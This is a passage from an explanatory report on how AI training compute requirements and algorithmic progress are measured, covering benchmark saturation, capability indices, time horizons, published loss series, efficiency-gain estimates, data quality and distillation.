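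Newer models in the database usually have more compute, better data, a newer architecture and more post-training, so even if the compute figures were exact, much of the rise in scores with compute may come from the other changes. The database is therefore best for studying trends over many years and many models, where errors partly average out, and is a poor test of how a tenfold increase in compute affects a single training recipe.

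### Families with published checkpoints

Testing one recipe requires models that differ in only one respect. The Pythia models, which Michaud and colleagues used to look for skills in text, come close. They have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Their developers published 154 checkpoints (saved states from different points in training) for each model. Researchers can therefore find out when a skill appeared, whether it appeared earlier in larger models, and exactly what text the model had been trained on by then.

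The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, these include checkpoints from the post-training stages. Others can use them to measure what each stage added to the same base model, which they can't do with what any closed developer has published.

The institute's *DataDecide* (2025) varies the training data. It covers 25 collections, with models of up to a billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens from three random starting points. Readers can measure the effect of the data by comparing runs that differ only in their text, and the variation due to chance by comparing runs that differ only in their starting point. The researchers used the set to test forecasts of which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model. Comparing two models of 150 million parameters, one trained on each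 collection, gave the right answer about 80% of the time, and none of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss on a fixed text. This made the results noisier. The next section covers what they found about the share of progress due to data.

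Controlled model families satisfy the conditions on compute and data, but they are small. By the 6ND rule, the largest *DataDecide* runs took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the largest Pythia run about 2 × 10²². OLMo 2 13B took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, still about 250 times less than 10²⁶. Testing a scaling law on these families therefore shows only whether it holds at their scale. Checkpoints saved before the learning rate finished falling also can't substitute for shorter finished runs.

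### Single tests and how they wear out

Checking a prediction also requires a score, and a single test gives useful scores only for a limited time. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no legitimate score can be much above 93%. The test easily separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but it has only a few points left to distinguish later models.

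A forecast of MMLU scores made today would be easy to get right, so it would test almost nothing. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using unsolved problems instead. Models can't have seen the answers to these, but they aren't regularly ordered by difficulty, so it is hard to fit a curve to them.

### Joining tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which adapts item response theory, a technique from educational testing. A model's score on a test is

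score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α sets how sharply scores rise on it. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a large table of scores. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, the table can have many gaps.

On a test with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, and one at 160 scores 88%. If another model scores 50% on a harder test, with a difficulty of 160, the formula gives it a capability of 160, even if it has no score on the easier test. This works only if some models have scores on both tests, since those scores determine how far apart the two difficulties are.

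The index is less precise for the best models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports, for example, a score of 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that interval covers nearly six months of progress. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, probably because few tests were hard enough to show how much better the model might be.

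The ECI's units also depend partly on its formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ and points out that equal steps on it need not be equal gains in ability. Developers also choose what to train for with popular tests in mind. If that affects all the tests together, a faster rise in the index may reflect training for the tests rather than faster improvement in the models' abilities. The ECI therefore solves the problem of saturation when checking training requirements, but training for the tests can still distort its scores.

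### Time horizons

METR measures capability in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits an S-curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein.

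The method needs tasks that the model fails, because if it completes nearly every task, the data contain little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Nobody could currently confirm a forecast that some amount of training will produce a horizon of a week, even if it were right.

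People also disagree about what the measured horizons mean for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatic grading favors tidy tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handled much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The horizons can still be valid scores on METR's tasks, but a training requirement derived from them would be too low for messier work.

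Epoch AI notes that growth in the horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, six months after growth in the ECI did. The two measures support each other only if they don't share the same faults, and the forum post on units casts doubt on that.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, a measure that developers had almost always kept secret. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. OpenAI calculated it on a fixed set of code from its codebase that was held out of training. Log-perplexity is the average loss that scaling laws predict. A value of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric-average probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

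GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic and published that company's losses too. (Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) 机器之心 gives figures from his comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

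| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Loss and capability do not always change together. The three models with losses near 0.90 differ by 22 points in capability, and o3 is 12 points above GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

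The figures also make it possible to check an assumption behind the estimated gain from reasoning training. Ho and Berg had to guess which earlier models the first reasoning models were built on, and they paired o1 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in each pair have practically the same loss, 0.904 for the first pair and 0.279 for the second. Equal losses don't prove that two models share a base, but a large difference would have ruled it out. The two Claude models differ by 10.5 points on the index.

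Loss is harder to distort than a test score, but OpenAI also pays attention to it. Pachocki calls this dataset the main one the company tracks, and teams that choose between recipes by their loss on it will gradually favor recipes that suit it. Kaplan lists changes that could instead raise the loss without making the finished model worse after reinforcement learning, such as altering how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. A difference of one or two hundredths in loss between two generations may therefore reflect a technical choice.

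### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's series of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest internal model, which had a loss of 0.732, from the fit.

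The earlier slope is an average over quite different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came two years later. The series therefore looks more like a drop, a long plateau and a second drop than slow progress followed by fast progress, and the plateau also needs explaining.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI helping with the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum reply to METR, the user gw (2026) gives a similar but more detailed explanation. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. This explanation is a reasonable default because it fits the plateau without requiring a change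 in the underlying rate of research. It relies on industry reporting and on a remark by OpenAI's president that a model from about March 2026 combined two years of work.

How much extra compute would explain the drop depends on the loss floor, which Pachocki says is unknown. Suppose loss on this code follows the exponent of the corrected Chinchilla fit, 0.178. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with the old methods would then take:

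| Assumed loss floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.761 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 870 times |

The exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, but the spread in the results matters more than the exact values. Ordinary growth in training budgets could explain all of the improvement if the floor is low, but methods or data must have improved a great deal if it is high. Because of this uncertainty, nobody can yet convert the series into a training requirement.

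According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capabilities, so a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than the total compute used to train it. This is consistent with McCandlish's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most models. Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply. It has not published the compute used for individual runs.

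The training data may also have become more similar to the test data. A developer who adds more code to the training mix will lower the loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Measuring loss on many kinds of text is one way to check for this problem. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma to measure loss across 546 domains of English and code, because a low loss on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low loss on others. If OpenAI's models had improved as sharply on legal documents and recipes as on its codebase, a shift in the training mix would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

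A change of tokenizer could account for part of the plateau. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If GPT-4o's tokens held 5% more text on average, its 0.904 would equal 0.861 per old token, and the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would be a real improvement of about 5%. The switch can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

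Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Results from two other developers now make an artifact specific to OpenAI less likely. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

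Anthropic's series also has a plateau followed by a drop, on a different scale. Its loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250, and it fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, both companies' best losses fell by about 19%. The similar size is probably a coincidence, since the scales and floors differ, but the similar shape is evidence that the drops are real. It doesn't show whether compute, methods or data caused them, because both companies could have changed all three.

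机器之心 reports METR's observation that capability, as measured by the ECI, did not accelerate nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in OpenAI's loss did. Some of the improvement may be specific to code, or post-training may not yet have made full use of the better base models. The index may also be too imprecise at the top to register the change.

Most of these explanations could be tested with a few more numbers for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop can be explained by compute. Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help. Tom Cunningham of METR, who contributed to their analysis, had already published a list of requests with other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They ask companies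 for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

The series could also be used to make a forecast. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. At METR's fitted rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The timing is easy to check, but almost any new result would satisfy the claim about capabilities. To make that claim checkable, a forecaster would have to name the tests and the scores before the model exists.

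## How fast requirements have fallen, and how much of the fall is due to data

An estimate of a training requirement goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. Forecasters account for this with a yearly rate of decline. If a requirement halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so halving every 8 months means a 2.8-fold fall each year. Differences in the rate compound, so over five years a threefold yearly fall divides the requirement by 243, while a tenfold yearly fall divides it by 100,000. Published rates range from under twofold to about 60-fold a year.

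### A line through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to fix a score and find the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. The slope of a line through these records on a logarithmic scale gives the yearly rate at which the requirement fell. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, with the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, as the target. By 2019, the best methods needed 44 times less compute to match it, a halving about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown warned that this may greatly understate progress in the field, because it leaves out how much compute the methods before AlexNet would have needed to do as well.

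Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the same idea to language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and drew a separate line for each of 12 score levels. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of 57-fold. The rate varied widely between levels: it was 8.6-fold at a score of 20, 17-fold at 30, 30,000-fold at 45 and 2.1-fold at 50.

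Extreme rates arise when two developers release similar models close together. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would amount to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The two companies had been working at the same time with different methods and budgets, so the fivefold difference was not a month's improvement, as a line through the two models would imply.

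Errors in the compute estimates cause another problem, because the method always selects the lowest figure. Suppose ten models reach a score using the same compute, but the estimates of that compute have random errors with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about a sixth of the true value. As more models come out, the lowest estimate will keep falling even if methods don't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200-fold because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute estimates for a couple of models.

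The rate remains fast without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which were trained with unusually large amounts of compute and which a critic suspected had driven the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. A comparison within one company also gives a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to about 40-fold a year. Part of that lead comes from long reasoning before each answer, but even the base models had similar scores.

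Scher's overall estimate was that the compute required falls 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As of September 2025, the least training compute used by any model that scored 65 on the index was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Scher predicted that the same score would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a year later. Checking this prediction would require the 2025 version of the index, since Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

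### A formula for capability, compute and date

The alternative is to use all the models and fit a formula that separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assume that

C = k·log₁₀ F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods and data. The constant k is the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The calculation has four steps:

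1. Estimate k from models that differ in compute but share a recipe. The researchers used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.
2. Subtract k·log₁₀ F from every model's capability, which leaves b.
3. Fit a line to b against release date. Its slope, g, is the yearly improvement.
4. Solve the formula for compute. A fixed capability needs log₁₀ F = (C − b)/k, which falls by g/k each year.

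Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that this study attributes 0.30 units of capability growth a year to better methods and data, and 0.27 to more compute. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, or by 0.65 orders of magnitude, k is about 0.41. The requirement then falls by 0.30/0.41, or 0.73 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 5.3. The study's main estimate is a factor of 6.

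The weak point is k. Total growth of 0.57 units a year is fairly easy to observe, but k determines how to divide it:

| Capability added by ten times the compute (k) | Yearly growth from compute | Yearly growth from methods and data | Yearly fall in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 15-fold |
| 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 2.9-fold |

Raising or lowering k by a quarter therefore changes the rate by a factor of two or three. If compute has a smaller effect, methods must account for more of the growth, and it also takes more compute to match each unit of that growth.

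An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fitted the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that requirements halved every 8 months. Its formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. Parker Whitfill, who has also made such estimates, objected that developers with more compute may also have better methods, which would make the fitted k wrong. Suppose the true k is 0.41, but developers with ten times the compute also have methods worth 0.10 units more. The fitted k will be 0.51, and the estimated fall will be 2.9-fold instead of 5.3-fold. If the smaller developers have the better methods instead, the estimate will be too high, at 15-fold.

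Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, calls the objection potentially devastating in an essay for Epoch AI. He says the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate, in which case requirements would fall by about 11% a year rather than threefold. The 2025 study reduced this bias by fitting k within one company's models, but its result therefore depends on just 12 models.

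The 2024 team also warned that methods and compute had improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that the fit can't reliably measure single innovations. Its estimate for the Transformer is almost two years of progress, or a factor of nearly 8, while Gundlach's extrapolated curves give a factor in the hundreds.

### Why the published rates differ

The table converts the main estimates to a yearly factor. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate comes from their 2025 study of how METR's time horizons would grow if growth in compute slowed. The last row is Ho's personal guess from February 2026.

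| Estimate | Task and period | Stage covered | Yearly fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Whole training run | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, about a decade from 2012 | Whole training run | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Scher | Language, 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
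| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language, to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language, to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.6-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho's guess | Language, early 2026 | Pre-training and post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Even these intervals depend on the data and methods used. When Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 study's interval with updated data, it widened to 1.5 to 64. The 2025 study also tried two other methods: an ordinary regression, which gave 20-fold a year, and lines fitted through the models that used the least training compute, which gave 10-fold, with individual results from 2 to 400.

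Some of the disagreement comes from how studies count compute. "Mostly pre-training" in the table means that the compute figures largely leave out post-training, while the scores include its benefits. On some tests, reasoning training raised scores about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would, so it makes recent requirements seem to fall faster. The figures also leave out the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

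The 2024 study measured loss on text, whereas the later language studies used tests of ability. Training data chosen to resemble test questions can raise test scores a lot without lowering the loss on ordinary text much. A rate based on tests therefore suits someone who wants those scores, but it probably overstates how fast the requirement falls for tasks that nobody trains for.

The studies also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, the time until somebody can repeat a result with less compute. People who follow a leader know that the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs, advantages that developers at the frontier lack. Predicting how good the next leading model will be requires the rate at which methods improve at the frontier, which may be faster or slower than catch-up. A method whose advantage grows with compute can also make requirements seem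 to fall when developers have only used more compute.

Company figures may also include improvements that don't reduce the number of operations in a training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that improvements were worth a factor of about four a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that his figure may include work to keep larger clusters of chips busy, which only lowers the cost of a run.

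All five intervals for language models contain the range from 2 to 5. This supports Ho's statement that requirements fall "several times per year". It doesn't support a more exact number, because the studies share much of their data and many of their faults.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

As a more concrete check, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates the total gain in compute efficiency from a curve fitted to OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, as Ho and Berg did for the first reasoning models, and takes the fifth root to get the yearly gain. The result is 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or 32-fold to about 3,100-fold over the five years.

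If the old methods needed 100 times GPT-3's compute to reach the new score, for example, the rate would be 100^(1/5), or 2.5-fold a year. If they needed 1,000 times, the rate would still be only fourfold a year. A long interval between models therefore makes the yearly rate much less sensitive to the compute estimate than it was in the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5.

In this comparison, improvements in methods between successive GPT models still make the gain look too small, as they do in Ho and Berg's estimate. Other differences make it look too large. The newer model reasons before it answers, has probably trained on more text that resembles MMLU's questions, and may have learned partly from a larger model. None of these would have helped a developer in 2020 who had only GPT-3's data and no better model to learn from.

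### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Ho guesses that training requirements fall tenfold a year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. At that rate, requirements would have fallen by a factor of nearly a million in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet both are Transformers with many parts in common. He argues that scale-dependent methods explain some of the gap and better data explains much of the rest.

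Patel and Han directly tested how much of the fall is due to data, using training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and seven collections with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. To measure gains in compute, they also trained at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three random starts at each. They used the same tokenizer and text length in every run and looked for the best model size for each combination and budget. To calculate the gain from a newer recipe or collection, they divided the compute the 2019 version needed for a given score by the compute at which the newer one first reached it.

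At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data collection gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from models. Patel and Han report 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add, data account for about two thirds of the progress and models for one third.

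The gains from better data and a newer recipe combine to less than their product. Moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for the recipe gives 44-fold. The shortfall suggests that a developer who already has good data gains less than 3.7-fold from a new recipe, or that one who already has the new recipe gains less than 12.0-fold from better data. Patel and Han describe data and model improvements as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. That result concerns scores at one budget rather than compute savings, and it rests on one run per combination.

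Most of the caveats concern scale. The largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, too little to show the value of methods that mainly help large models. Patel and Han think that model research contributed mainly by making larger budgets usable, by preventing failures that occur only in long runs or on many chips. Such work hardly affects a small experiment. The ten tests were mostly multiple-choice, and the collections can rank differently on different tests. The Pile, for example, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, court opinions and code don't help with everyday English questions.

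The experiment also didn't measure gains from text written by paid experts or by other models, because most of the newer collections are selections from the same crawl of the web. The 1.57-fold rate therefore measures one narrow kind of progress and doesn't refute the higher rates in the table.

### How better text saves compute

Much web text is irrelevant to any given test. Suppose a collection of 10 trillion tokens contains 500 billion that teach what a test measures, and a filter keeps all of those and 500 billion others. The useful share rises from 5% to 50%. Training a model of fixed size on the same amount of useful text then takes a tenth as many tokens and a tenth of the compute. Real filters are less exact. For some recent collections, developers train a small classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance, and keep those it rates highest.

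The saving in this example is limited because only a trillion tokens remain. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 50-billion-parameter model, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-3. A developer with a larger budget has to repeat the text or use lower-quality pages. Large models may also lose less from poor text, since they have the capacity to learn it along with everything else. For both reasons, Patel and Han expect filtering to help less in the largest runs.

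Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI calls the best case for the importance of data, goes further and thinks most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers have replaced raw web pages with text aimed at the tasks they care about, much of it written by models or by paid experts. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, which is good evidence that developers value such data but doesn't show how much compute the data save. Millidge also expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about things like obscure old forum posts. If he is right, the requirement for the favored tasks fell partly because developers stopped spending compute on other tasks.

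One comparison gives a rough idea of how far better data reduces compute requirements outside small experiments. In 2024, the DataComp-LM project, which studies how to select training text, trained a model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 language tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. Not all of this reduction came from better text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B well past the compute-optimal point to get a capable small model, so its training compute is a poor measure of the minimum needed for that performance.

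The other comparison is between GPT-2 and nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this factor of about 600 might break down: 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from faster programs, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.57. The essay offers the breakdown as a plausible guess, so the agreement is weak support.

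### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some of the largest apparent savings come from distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) helps train a smaller one (the student). Ordinary text gives a model only the token that came next. The teacher can also supply the probability of every alternative, so each example carries more information. It can instead generate new text for the student to train on, which is one source of synthetic data.

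DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, its teacher, so a study that counts only each model's own training would record a gain of more than 30-fold. A fair account also divides the teacher's compute among its students, so distillation can save a great deal of compute only when many models share a teacher. With one student, it saves nothing. With ten, the total is 13% of BERT's compute per student, and with a hundred it is 4%.

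Running the teacher also takes compute, which the usual definition of training compute leaves out. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates training text for a student with 8 billion. Generating each token takes 2 × 400 billion, or 8 × 10¹¹, FLOP, and training the student on it takes 6 × 8 billion, or 4.8 × 10¹⁰, FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes about 17 times as much compute as training on it.

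Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the forecast. An estimate of how soon a small company could copy a leading model should leave it out if the company can get the teacher's outputs. Scher therefore sees no reason to exclude distilled models from estimates of catch-up, but notes that leading developers can restrict access to their models. No teacher exists for a level of ability that no model has reached. Epoch AI points out that if the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a model of similar ability with less compute, but doesn't let another 10²⁵ FLOP run surpass it. Multiplying that run's compute by DistilBERT's gain would give a meaningless figure for effective compute.

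Distillation doesn't obviously explain all of the fast rates. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis, and got similar results when they included them. But developers often don't disclose how they made their data, so the main analysis probably still contained some distilled models.

### A company's claim of a much larger gain

Magic, a company that develops coding models, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. That would be a much larger gain than any yearly rate that Patel and Han measured. Magic attributes it to dozens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data.

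Magic compared losses in bits per byte on material it had kept out of training. The gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on recent research papers and 127-fold on solutions to mathematics problems. The gain over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematics was only 15-fold. Differences this large suggest that the choice of training data explains much of the result. Magic chose its data mainly for coding and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects like local news, so the gain doesn't describe language modelling in general.

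Magic made these measurements itself on private test sets, so outsiders can't repeat them. Another company, Fireworks, checked the open models' scores but not Magic's. For comparison, Magic cites gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark. A forecaster should wait for an outside test before lowering any requirement by a factor of 50.

### Falling prices are a different trend

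The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen even faster than training requirements have by most estimates. Tadepalli cites price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These figures include the effects of cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. After removing the effect of hardware, a study of open models found that the compute needed to run a model with a given score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

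That is close to the 2.8-fold estimate for pre-training, but the causes differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in inference compute to distillation, in which small models learn from ever better large ones. Developers can also lower the price by training a smaller model on more data, though this takes more training compute.

A model that takes less compute to train can also cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of Qwen2.5-72B's training compute, but its price per token is about the same and it writes many more tokens in each answer. Tadepalli combines the inference estimate with three training estimates, giving half the weight to inference, and gets 2.5-fold a year. That weighting suits a model of how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, but an estimate of the compute for a future training run should use only the training estimates.
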